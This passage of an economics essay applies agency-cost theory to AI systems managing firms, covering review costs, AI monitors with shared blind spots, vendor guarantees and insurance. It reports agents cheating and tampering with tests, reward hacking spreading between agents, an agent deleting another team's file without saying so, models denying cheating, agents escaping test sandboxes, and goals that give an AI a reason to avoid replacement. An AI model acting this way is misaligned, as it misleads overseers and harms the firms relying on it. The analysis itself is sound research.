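Here *a* is the share of decisions the system takes without human review, *c* is the cost of one review, and *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed decision, before allowing for the spread of errors, which β measures. For example, an unchecked sales forecast may lead to a bad order, and if nobody checks the order either, the warehouse may fill with the wrong goods.

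Raising *a* slightly changes the cost at the rate −c + h + 2βha. Setting this to zero gives the cheapest share to leave unreviewed:

a* = (c − h)/(2βh).

If the harm *h* is at least as large as the review cost *c*, a* is zero or negative and the firm should review everything. If *h* is at most c/(1 + 2β), it should review nothing. With β = 1.5, a ratio *h*/*c* of 0.3 gives a* = 0.78, and a ratio of 0.8 gives 0.08. Darapaneni and colleagues report the 0.78 figure but describe the harm in that case as a third of the review cost, which would give 0.67.

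The table sets the cost of a review at $100 and keeps β at 1.5. All amounts are dollars per decision.

| Harm, *h* | Best share unreviewed | Spent on review | Harm that remains | Total | Total if people review everything | Total if nobody reviews anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.78 | 22.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 100 | 75 |
| 60 | 0.22 | 77.8 | 17.8 | 95.6 | 100 | 150 |
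| 80 | 0.08 | 91.7 | 7.5 | 99.2 | 100 | 200 |

Spending on review is a monitoring expenditure, and the harm that remains at the best level of review is a residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's narrow sense.

The best policy is very sensitive to the harm, *h*, ranging from no review at $25 to full review at $100. If a firm believes the harm is $30 when it is really $60, it leaves 78 percent of decisions unreviewed and bears a cost of $123.30 per decision, which is worse than reviewing everything. If it believes the harm is $60 when it is really $30, it reviews too much and bears $86.70 instead of $72.80. Underestimating the harm adds about $28 per decision and overestimating it adds about $14, so a firm that is unsure should lean towards more review.

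All firms should be unsure for now, because nobody has estimated these parameters, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest logging a system's actions for a week, noting which ones people reviewed and which did harm, and calculating *h*/*c* and β from the log. That might work for a purchasing system that makes small mistakes often, but a week of an AI manager's decisions would provide almost no evidence about failures as rare as an acquisition that goes wrong once in ten years.

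The model also assumes that all decisions are alike and that a review prevents all the harm. If reviewers catch only half the harmful decisions and errors don't spread, a $100 review is worth paying for only when *h* exceeds $200. The differences between decisions matter more for an executive. An acquisition with a 1 percent chance of a $100 million mistake has an *h* of $1 million, so a $200,000 review pays for itself if it catches at least a fifth of such mistakes. Darapaneni and colleagues accordingly recommend a separate level of autonomy for each class of action. A board would probably keep reviewing the largest decisions one by one, as boards do now, and save money on small ones.

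Sometimes the firm cannot choose the cheapest level of review. Darapaneni and colleagues read Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation as requiring human review of decisions with legal effects on a person, whatever it costs. The firm may also have too few reviewers. If *h* is $80 and its staff can check only a tenth of the decisions, the cost per decision rises from $99.20 to $179.20.

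In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under certain assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of an expected loss on preventing it. Their result concerned information security, and it does not hold in the review model. When *h* is $60, the loss without any review is $150 and the best spending on review is $77.80, or 52 percent of that loss. The ceiling depends on how quickly spending reduces the loss, so a board shouldn't use the 37 percent figure to cap spending on supervising an AI manager without knowing that rate.

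Cheaper reviews would change the result more than better calibration would. If the cost of a review fell from $100 to $25 while *h* stayed at $30, the firm should review everything, and its total cost would fall from $72.80 to $25. The obvious way to get reviews that cheap is to have another AI system do them.

### AI supervisors

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models a designer who employs a team of AI workers and an AI supervisor. The supervisor can spend resources on measuring the team's output more precisely. The designer cannot see how much it spends, so he ties its pay to the team's measured output. Because the supervisor dislikes fluctuating pay, it has a reason to reduce measurement error. This also makes the workers' pay less risky, since it depends on the same measurements, and lets the designer give them stronger incentives. But he has to compensate the supervisor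 for its effort and risk, which Ray calls "a second layer of incentive frictions".

Ray finds that a supervisor is most useful when measurement is moderately difficult. If output is easy to measure, a fixed automatic check is good enough, and if output is very hard to measure, motivating the supervisor costs too much. Better supervisors can handle larger teams, and the best ones should supervise the best workers.

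Ray's model is hard to apply to an AI manager because it assumes that AI systems want to be paid. Ray interprets their dislike of risk as a preference for safety or a need to avoid running out of computing resources. Better measurement helps in the model only by making pay less risky, so if the systems did not dislike risk, the supervisor would do no measuring and the designer would not need it to. If real systems are indifferent to money, the results about pay don't apply to them. The advice to use a fixed check where one is good enough still seems sound, since a payment limit needs no supervision of its own.

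Kolt calls the use of AI systems to monitor other AI systems promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors have the same weaknesses and people may come to rely on them too much. Catalini and colleagues warn that the monitor and the system it monitors may share blind spots. Suppose an AI manager makes 100 harmful decisions a year and an AI supervisor catches 90 percent of those it is able to recognise. If it can recognise them all, 10 get through. If both systems run on the same underlying model and 60 of the decisions come from a misunderstanding they share, the supervisor can recognise only the other 40. It catches 36 of those, and 64 harmful decisions get through. The firm might well conclude that it was safe, because it would see the supervisor working quickly and often finding problems.

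Adding a third system to check the second raises the same question. Darapaneni and colleagues compare this to the corporate governance problem of who monitors the monitor, and insist that at least one participant in the chain check against an independent source. For an AI manager, that could be the bank's own statements or a price someone got by phoning a supplier. People can also inspect the supervisor from time to time. Darapaneni and colleagues give an example from data protection in which an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of finding a particular faulty control is 32 percent in one year and 69 percent over three. The same arithmetic applies to the controls on an AI manager, but three years is a long time to leave a fault in place when the manager works so quickly. A firm could learn more,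 sooner, by planting known errors in the log and counting how many the supervisor misses, provided the supervisor can't distinguish them from real ones.

AI supervisors therefore reduce the number of human reviews, but not to zero. The size of the reduction depends mostly on how much the supervisors' mistakes differ from the manager's.

### What the board learns

Boards learn about a company partly because chief executives ask them for help. Ferreira and Li (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* that AI can disrupt this even while the chief executive is human. In their model, the chief executive finds a possible deal and immediately learns whether she can assess it. If she can't, she can ask the board, which assesses it correctly with probability *p*. But asking reveals that she couldn't assess the deal herself, and a tough board will then replace her, so she would lose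 *B*, the value she places on keeping the job.

Let π be the probability that the board is tough and *w* the chief executive's bonus for a successful deal. Asking the board for help gives her *pw* + (1 − π)*B*, and keeping quiet gives her *B*, so she asks only if π is at most *pw*/*B*. Shareholders who want her to ask may therefore prefer a board that is friendly to her. If she also has a private AI adviser that solves the problem with probability κ, where κ is less than *p*, keeping quiet becomes more attractive, and she asks only if π is at most (*p* − κ)*w*/*B*. With the values from Ferreira and Li's graphs (*p* = 0.6, *B* = 0.048 and κ = 0.2), the best bonus falls from 0.040 to 0.033 and the best π from 0.50 to 0.28. The firm keeps more weak chief executives and loses value. The executives gain nothing, since lower pay cancels out their greater job security.

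She never uses the AI adviser in place of the board in this equilibrium, but its availability is enough to weaken the board. If AI instead makes her better at assessing deals herself, the board still becomes friendlier, but the firm is better off overall.

Giving the board AI too helps if it improves the directors' advice, but it reverses the effect only if it considerably increases their advantage over the chief executive's AI. In a summary on the blog of the ECGI, a corporate governance research network, Ferreira doubts that it will, because chief executives use AI daily and most independent directors work part-time. Software that lets the board discover the chief executive's difficulties on its own makes no difference in the model, because the friendly board has already persuaded her to disclose them.

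The argument depends on *B*, the value the manager places on keeping its job. An AI manager that placed no value on this would ask for help whenever the board's advice was better than its own judgment, and the board could supervise it as strictly as it liked without losing information. Supervising it would therefore be cheaper than supervising a human chief executive. This advantage disappears if the manager's goals give it a reason to avoid replacement, as a ten-year market share target might.

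Two other assumptions are harder to apply to AI managers. The human chief executive in the model knows when a problem is beyond her, whereas Ferreira and Li assume that an AI system always offers a solution, even when it is wrong. An AI manager that doesn't recognise its own limits won't ask for help, however little it cares about keeping its job. The model also assumes that the board gives better advice than the AI system does. Once that stops being true, a manager that wants the best decision has no reason to consult the directors, and they stop hearing about problems for a reason unrelated to job security.

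Ferreira and Li consider an AI system that finds deals by itself. If the system is good enough, the firm stops paying the chief executive to look for deals, and both her bonus and π fall to zero. Because π measures only the board's readiness to dismiss a human, this result does not justify leaving an AI manager unsupervised.

A board with an AI manager would do better not to wait for the system to request advice. It can require the system to refer certain decisions to the board, such as any entry into a new country. It can also have someone other than the AI manager prepare the directors' papers from the logs. Both measures take directors' time, which the firm has to weigh against what it saves on share options.

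## Bonding expenditures

Bonding expenditures are Jensen and Meckling's term for what a manager spends to guarantee his own good behaviour. An AI manager has nothing to pay with, so guarantees of its conduct come from vendors, insurers or the firm itself. Many of these guarantees protect outsiders rather than shareholders.

### Why a manager binds himself

The owner who sold half his firm gained 2 by paying for an outside audit, because buyers paid more for the shares once the audit limited his perks. Jensen and Meckling expect him to keep buying guarantees as long as they add more to his wealth than the lost perks were worth to him. An executive who never owned the firm has a similar motive, since a board that trusts him may pay him more or let him make more decisions.

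A guarantee can also reveal what kind of manager is offering it. Suppose a candidate for chief executive can promise to pay the firm $10 million if an audit shows that he stole from it. An honest candidate puts the chance of having to pay at 1 percent, since auditors make mistakes, so he expects to pay $100,000 on average. A dishonest one puts it at 20 percent and expects to pay $2 million. If the job is worth $500,000 to either of them, including anything he would steal, only the honest candidate will make the promise. The 1976 model does not include this effect, since its investors already predict the manager's behaviour correctly on average.

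### What the guarantees require of the manager

A manager can use bonding to promise good conduct or compensation for bad conduct. Audits, contractual limits and explicit bonds each depend on different facts about the manager.

A manager needs money to pay for an audit, and the audit reassures nobody unless he has something to lose if the auditors find a problem. To agree to a contractual limit, he needs the legal capacity to sign a contract and a reason to keep to it, such as the threat of a lawsuit or a ruined career. An insurer typically provides the bond against misconduct, paying the firm if the manager steals and then trying to recover the money from him. The insurer is more likely to recover it if he has savings or future earnings, and the prospect of prison makes him less likely to steal.

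| What the guarantee relies on | Human executive | AI manager |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Savings, salary and shares | None; any deposit is someone else's money |
| Capacity to contract | Yes | No; the vendor or the firm has to sign |
| Career | Future pay depends on his record | No pay; replacement matters only if its goals make it matter |
| Reputation | Follows him from job to job | Belongs to a model version and its vendor |
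| Liability to punishment | Damages, disqualification, prison | None |

Reputation is the least clear-cut of these forms of bonding. If 500 firms use the same version of an AI manager for a year, a board can examine a record of 500 firm-years, far more than any human candidate could offer. But a new version may behave differently, and so may the same version under another firm's settings. The record is useful as evidence about the system, but the system doesn't fear for its reputation as a human executive might, although its vendor does.

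Someone could put up money on the AI system's behalf. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of AI agents, cites a proposal by Hu and Chen for stakes behind autonomous agents. Such stakes are probably the closest equivalent to a bond posted by the system itself. If a vendor deposits $1 million that the firm may keep when the AI manager breaks a rule, the deposit compensates the firm but doesn't deter the system if the system is indifferent to money.

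Rhee calls an AI system with legal personality "a dead end of liability" because it has no assets for creditors to claim and people could use it to escape their debts. If the firm owns or rents its AI manager, outsiders can still sue the firm, but shareholders, who could have sued a dishonest human executive, cannot sue the software.

When an AI system replaces a human manager, it seems better to treat the system's vendor as a second agent of the firm, because the vendor sells the management services and has money and a reputation to lose. If only the manager's own spending counted, bonding expenditures would fall to zero, because the AI system spends nothing, and the vendor's spending would be left out.

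### Vendor warranties and indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover a customer's losses from certain claims. Microsoft and Google Cloud introduced indemnities for generative AI in 2023. These cover intellectual property claims, such as a claim that a system copied someone's text, so they would not help a firm whose AI manager overpaid for an acquisition.

Some vendors go further and guarantee their customers a level of performance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes aiSure, a product that the reinsurer Munich Re has sold since 2018 to back such guarantees. This is close to what Jensen and Meckling had in mind, because the vendor pays to make its own promise credible. But the guarantee needs a measure of performance that both sides accept. An error rate in fraud detection is suitable, whereas the two sides may argue for years about whether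 a decision to enter the Brazilian market was good.

Contracts also limit what the vendor has to pay. A cap equal to a year's fees is common in business software, although firms rarely publish the caps they negotiate. With that cap, a firm that pays $1 million a year for its AI manager would recover at most $1 million after a $20 million failure.

The cap also weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent the failure. Suppose the vendor could spend $300,000 a year on extra safeguards for this customer, which would cut the yearly chance of a $20 million failure from 5 to 2 percent. The expected annual loss would fall from $1 million to $400,000, so the safeguards are worth buying, and a vendor liable for the whole loss would buy them. With a $1 million cap, they would reduce the vendor's expected liability by only $30,000 a year, so it would buy them only if it cared a lot about its reputation.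 The cap would have to be at least $10 million for the reduction in liability to cover the cost of the safeguards.

Full liability would cost this vendor $700,000 a year, with $300,000 going to safeguards and $400,000 to expected compensation. The vendor would try to recover this through its charges, and how much it recovered would depend on its pricing power. Even if the firm paid all of it, the firm would be $300,000 better off than if it had borne the original $1 million itself. Only the $300,000 spent on safeguards is a bonding expenditure. The $400,000 is residual loss that the vendor has agreed to pay, and a total of agency costs should include it only once.

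A firm may struggle to collect on a warranty. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the firm may blame the developer for a failure, and the developer may reply that the firm configured the system badly. Both could be right, since an AI manager's decisions depend on the model and on the firm's instructions.

### Insurance for AI decisions

A specialist insurance market has developed since 2025. Armilla AI (2026), which sells policies backed by the Lloyd's of London market, offers liability cover of up to $25 million per organisation, including for autonomous agents. Leung and colleagues report that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit. According to Fortune (2025), its auditors try to make a system leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the premium depends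 on how safe the system proves to be. Both vendors and their customers can buy the cover.

AgentInsured, an anonymous website about this market, estimates that $5 million of cover costs $15,000 to $45,000 a year in 2026. It suggests a low to mid six-figure sum for €15 million or more, but says there are no standard rates. Before the insurer's expenses, the premiums for $5 million of cover would fund one full payout about every 111 years at the high end of the range and every 333 years at the low end. Insurers have too little claims history to know whether full payouts would be that rare.

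Meanwhile, other insurers are withdrawing. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Leung and colleagues also list a broader exclusion by the insurer W. R. Berkley, which applies to professional liability, fiduciary liability, and directors' and officers' insurance. The exclusion from directors' and officers' insurance matters most here, because directors could lose their cover just as an AI manager increases their exposure.

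Accounts differ on how far insurers have gone in excluding AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports in November that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients have not checked their own policies. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, as saying that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. But Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found in August that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. The accounts differ partly because they concern different kinds of policy. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, from an American law firm, warns that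 insurers are narrowing each kind separately, which can leave a loss that no policy covers.

An AI manager's mistakes could easily fall outside a firm's insurance. Most cyber policies are written for security breaches, such as a stolen password, and Claims Journal reports that some insurers may not count a costly decision as a cyber event if the AI agent was working as designed. Liability policies pay for harm to people outside the firm, so if an AI manager overpays the firm's suppliers by $400,000, the shareholders bear the loss. A bond against a human executive's misconduct has the same gap, because it covers theft but not poor judgment about suppliers.

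Insurers are especially wary of a single failure that affects many customers at once. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues say that three providers supply the underlying models for over 80 percent of deployments, and they advise insurers to exclude losses from those providers' failures for now. Trout works for AIUC, which profits from selling cover, so advice to sell less of it deserves some weight. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers such a failure across many firms. A firm can therefore insure against some of its own AI manager's mistakes, but may be uninsured when a fault in the underlying model causes the same mistake at many firms.

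How an insurance premium is classified depends on who pays it. If the vendor buys a policy to reassure customers, the cost of providing that reassurance is bonding. If the firm buys a policy for itself, the premium is not bonding, because the only guarantee on the manager's behalf comes from an insurer that the firm itself pays. Suppose the firm's premium is $45,000 and average payouts are $30,000. The $30,000 is residual loss spread evenly over the years. Of the other $15,000, any part that pays for inspecting the system is monitoring, and it is simplest to add the rest to residual loss.

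### Capital requirements and strict liability

Lawyers have proposed making some of these guarantees compulsory. Rhee would let AI systems manage firms as legal persons only if someone provides money to cover the harm they do. He doubts insurance would be enough, because early policies would have speculative prices and fixed limits that might be too low. He would add a liability fund, an idea he calls "bonding limited liability". Each AI-managed firm could pay into its own fund, or all of them could pay into a common one.

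He also considers making the managed firm's owners liable for everything the AI manager does. He rejects this because the owners would take on more liability while giving up control, and would have little reason to appoint an AI manager.

A common fund works well when failures are rare and unrelated. If a thousand firms each contribute $100,000, the fund has $100 million and can pay for ten failures of $10 million. If half of those firms run on the same model and it causes a $10 million failure at each of them, claims reach $5 billion and the fund can pay only 2% of them.

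Armour and Eidenmüller consider companies with no human directors, where an injured customer or neighbour would have no manager to sue. They would make the company strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for harm that its algorithms unlawfully cause. A rule based on carelessness would leave many victims without compensation, and courts would struggle to decide how careful an algorithm ought to be. Such a rule would also give firms no reason to do less of an activity that stays dangerous even when done carefully. They accept that strict liability discourages innovation.

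Strict liability achieves little if the company cannot pay, so they would require insurance, with a minimum that depends on the line of business. A company would have to prove it was insured before it could register. They reject high minimum capital because it would keep out new firms and because ordinary losses may have used up the capital before victims make their claims. A separate fund like Rhee's would also keep out new firms, but ordinary losses would not use it up if the firm could spend it only on victims' claims.

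Armour and Eidenmüller would hold the company liable rather than the vendor, because the company chooses and configures the algorithm and can prevent failures most cheaply. This argument was more convincing in 2020, when a business algorithm was usually a narrow program trained on the firm's own data. A firm that rents a general-purpose model can change its instructions and permissions, but the vendor is better placed to correct a fault that arose in training. Shifting liability to the vendor would also be difficult because, as Armour and Eidenmüller point out, courts would have to override the limits in the vendor's contract.

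Compulsory insurance also requires insurers willing to sell it. If they exclude failures of the underlying model, a law requiring full cover would effectively ban AI managers, while a law allowing the exclusion would leave victims unprotected in the worst cases.

Liability funds and strict liability may be good policy, and they give shareholders a reason to supervise an AI manager closely, but neither gives shareholders the guarantee that a bond from the manager would. The money in a firm's liability fund belonged to the shareholders to begin with, and they lose it when the fund pays a victim. Strict liability makes them pay for more of the harm their firm does to others.

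### Telling bonding from monitoring

Technical limits can stop a manager from doing certain things even if it has no wealth. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore describe constraints built into an AI system as bonding and human review of its actions as monitoring.

This draws the line between monitoring and bonding in a different place from Jensen and Meckling, who count budget limits and operating rules as monitoring when the principal imposes them, and contractual limits as bonding when the manager offers them. Their distinction depends on who offers the limit and who bears the cost of providing it and of its failure, not on where the limit is in the software.

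Suppose an AI manager may commit no more than $2 million a month to any one supplier. The software that enforces this limit costs $50,000 a year to maintain, and the firm loses $150,000 a year in profit on bargains it has to pass up. The board could set the limit and have its staff maintain it. Alternatively, the AI's vendor could offer the limit as part of its contract, maintain it at its own expense, and promise to repay any loss from spending above it.

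| | Board imposes the cap | Vendor guarantees the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance, $50,000 | Firm pays | Vendor pays |
| Missed bargains, $150,000 | Firm bears | Firm bears |
| Loss if the cap fails | Firm bears | Vendor repays |
| Class under Darapaneni and colleagues' rule | Bonding | Bonding |
| Class under the test of who offers and who pays | Monitoring | Bonding |

The total is $200,000 in both cases, and the vendor may well add its $50,000 to the firm's bill. The test therefore has to depend on who bears the cost before prices adjust.

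A board can quickly raise a spending cap it set itself, so the cap restrains the AI manager but not a director who wants to send business to his own freight company. A cap set by the AI vendor restrains the directors too if raising it requires the vendor's consent. But this makes the firm less flexible. If a flooded factory needs $5 million of repairs from one contractor, the firm has to wait for the vendor's approval.

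Most limits on AI managers count as monitoring by this test. If a firm chooses a limit on a vendor's settings page, the firm has imposed it, even though the vendor wrote the software. The same is true if the AI manager recommends the limit, since it bears none of the cost. Some products combine monitoring with insurance. Harbor, a start-up described in Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), plans to watch a company's AI agents, block bad actions and put its own money behind the remaining risk. A firm that bought this service would be paying for both, while a vendor that bought it to reassure its customers would be bonding.

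A vendor's promise not to update the model is bonding if the vendor has to pay for breaking it. The vendor then has to keep an old version running, and the firm gets a manager whose behaviour will not change because of an update. The firm also keeps that version's faults and misses later improvements. If the firm runs its own copy of a model and decides not to update it, that decision is monitoring.

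Software limits on an AI manager's permissions can fail, even if nobody can widen those permissions. Claims Journal reports that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped controlled test environments in 2026 and attacked other companies' systems without direct instructions, though no damage was reported. A vendor's promise to pay if a limit fails is therefore a stronger guarantee than its assurance that the limit cannot fail.

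A system can also cause a loss while staying within its limits. In Darapaneni and colleagues' purchasing case, the system was authorized to spend up to 50,000 rupees per order, and it placed forty overpriced orders within that limit. A vendor that had guaranteed the system would not exceed the limit would not have owed the firm any compensation.

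## Residual loss

A firm that supervises its manager as closely as is worthwhile still loses something. With human managers, economists usually trace this loss to perks, withheld effort, empire building, excessive caution and entrenchment. An AI manager has no personal motive for any of these, but its training or objective can lead to similar decisions.

### Perks

In the example of the owner who sells half his firm, perks are worth nothing to an AI manager, so *F* falls to zero. The table compares the owner's position if he stays on as manager with his position if an AI system replaces him, before counting the vendor's fee.

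| $ millions, half the firm sold | Perks, *F* | Monitoring | Value of firm | Founder's cash and shares | Worth of perks to him | His total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder manages, with monitoring | 9 | 1 | 90 | 90 | 12 | 102 |
| AI system manages | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| AI system manages, founder keeps an office costing 4 | 4 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 8 | 104 |

The firm is worth 10 more under the AI manager, but the founder is 2 worse off, because he has lost perks that he valued at 12. He would rather keep the job, unless he dislikes the work. To address this, the contract in the last row lets him keep an office costing 4 but no other perks. He then has 104, as much as when he owned the whole firm, and agency costs are zero.

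If the manager was a hired executive, the shareholders gain the whole 10. Of that, 6 comes from lower gross agency costs and 4 from a lower management fee.

An AI manager can still give the firm's money away. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Employees talked it into giving discounts and free items, and into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too eager to please customers. The company later installed the system in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. Futurism reported that it started with $1,000 there and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

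### Withheld effort

An AI system has no reason to avoid hard work, which should greatly reduce the residual loss if Jensen and Meckling were right about how much withheld effort matters. But a manager can miss opportunities without being lazy. In Anthropic's first *Project Vend* report, a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. The system replied that it would keep the request in mind, and so passed up the $85 difference.

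Andon Labs, which helped run that shop, later put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a real store in San Francisco. *When an AI agent opens a new store* quotes Backlund, one of the founders, as saying that Luna can do each task in running a store, but that turning a profit may need something more strategic. By then, in spring 2026, the store had taken in only $2,000.

A closer counterpart to shirking is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring method. A lazy executive might report that he has inspected a factory when he has only telephoned it. An AI agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes likewise misleads its employer into believing the work was done properly.

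### Empire building and entrenchment

Executives of larger companies tend to earn more and enjoy more status, so some overpay for acquisitions. An AI manager gains neither pay nor status from size, so it would overpay to grow only if its objective rewarded growth, as a market share target does.

Empire building can be hard to distinguish from bad judgment using the accounts alone. Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit, and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions large unnecessary orders. Luna probably misjudged demand, though an executive who liked a well-stocked store might have placed the same orders. The empire building can also come from people rather than the AI. Anthropic opened branches of its AI-run shop in New York and London because staff there wanted them, before the business could reliably make a profit on even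 its most popular items.

A human manager may entrench himself by hiding bad results or choosing projects that only he can run. An AI manager has no salary to protect, though a long-term target can give it a reason to avoid replacement. Shareholders need the board to be able to remove the manager easily, but they also need to prevent customers from doing so. During a vote in *Project Vend* on a name for the shop's AI chief executive, an employee using the shop claimed without evidence that his whole department supported one suggestion. The shop system accepted the claim and then announced that a member of staff called Mihir was the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to take back control.

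### Excessive caution

Shareholders can spread their money over many firms, but an executive has only one job. Suppose a project costs $20 million and has a 60 percent chance of bringing in $50 million, and otherwise brings in nothing. The firm would gain $10 million on average, so the shareholders want the project. The executive expects a $1 million bonus if it succeeds and would lose a job worth $3 million to him if it fails. On average he would lose $600,000, so he turns it down.

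An AI manager that places no value on the job would approve the project, though it might also approve projects that are too risky for the firm's lenders. Avoiding the losses from rejected projects could be one of the larger savings, because these projects leave no trace in the accounts and boards find such losses hard to monitor.

Training can also make a system cautious. Developers train their systems to avoid harm and to ask for permission when in doubt, and a system that asks too readily will miss good deals while it waits for an answer. There is much less evidence on excess caution than on cheating, so nobody can say how much of the saving it would use up.

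### How often AI agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often agents from 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

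| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so a firm's choice of model matters a lot. The order near the top is less certain, because the confidence intervals are wide. The one for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A low cheating rate also doesn't guarantee that a system resists instructions hidden in the documents it reads, like the one in the seller's catalogue. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's test of this, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places for not cheating.

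Every model that Britain's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks attempted to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it. The institute used another AI system to find the cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds, since that system may have missed some cases.

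The measured rate of cheating depends heavily on how closely people look for it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs, mostly by looking up solutions or reading the answers from files they were not supposed to open. Earlier audits of a similar benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. The lower figure came from NIST, the American standards agency, which cautions that its numbers reflect what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model.

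Kouremetis also calculated that the models appeared to complete 41.5 percent of the exercises on average, but completed only 26.1 percent without cheating. A board that looked only at reported results would likewise overestimate its AI manager's performance.

### Cheating that spreads

An AI manager will often work with other AI agents, and a rate measured on single agents may not hold in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

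When agents worked alone, 7 percent broke the rule. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which marked code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When the team instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy.

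Warnings reduced cheating more than catching the cheats did. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating submissions, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent had posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 when there had been two warnings.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

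These were all programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another team's finding that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so which models are more susceptible may depend on the setting.

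The effect of the "accepted" label is probably the most important result for a firm. Suppose an AI purchasing agent splits an order to stay below an approval limit and the payment software pays both invoices. Other agents that read the purchasing history will find a method that worked and a record showing that the firm accepted it. The firm's automatic checks can therefore raise the rate of bad decisions. Handing the work to a fresh agent with only written notes may be a simple remedy. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39 percent, close to the 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record.

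### Mistakes and divergence

An AI manager can cause losses by trying to do what the shareholders want and failing, or by trying to do something else. Both can be residual losses if the shareholders would have decided better in its place, but they call for different remedies. Better tools and newer models should reduce mistakes, which usually show up in the results. Divergence from what the shareholders want can persist as the AI becomes more capable, and may even improve the results that the board sees.

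The early business trials mostly recorded mistakes. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had AI agents run a simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock its products, looked for a support team that did not exist, declared the business closed and then objected to the fees it was still paying. The agent lost its business because it was confused, not because it was pursuing another aim.

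In the second phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic used newer models, let the shop system see what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, which suggests that most of the early losses were mistakes, since better information and a fixed procedure wouldn't have removed a wish to pursue other goals. The shop system and its AI chief executive still made mistakes out of ignorance. They were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

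AI agents still make mistakes in more recent trials. In *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark from October, they manage a network of vending machines in which every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules. This comparison is a more useful measure of loss than a profit figure, because a competent manager could have earned at least as much as the program.

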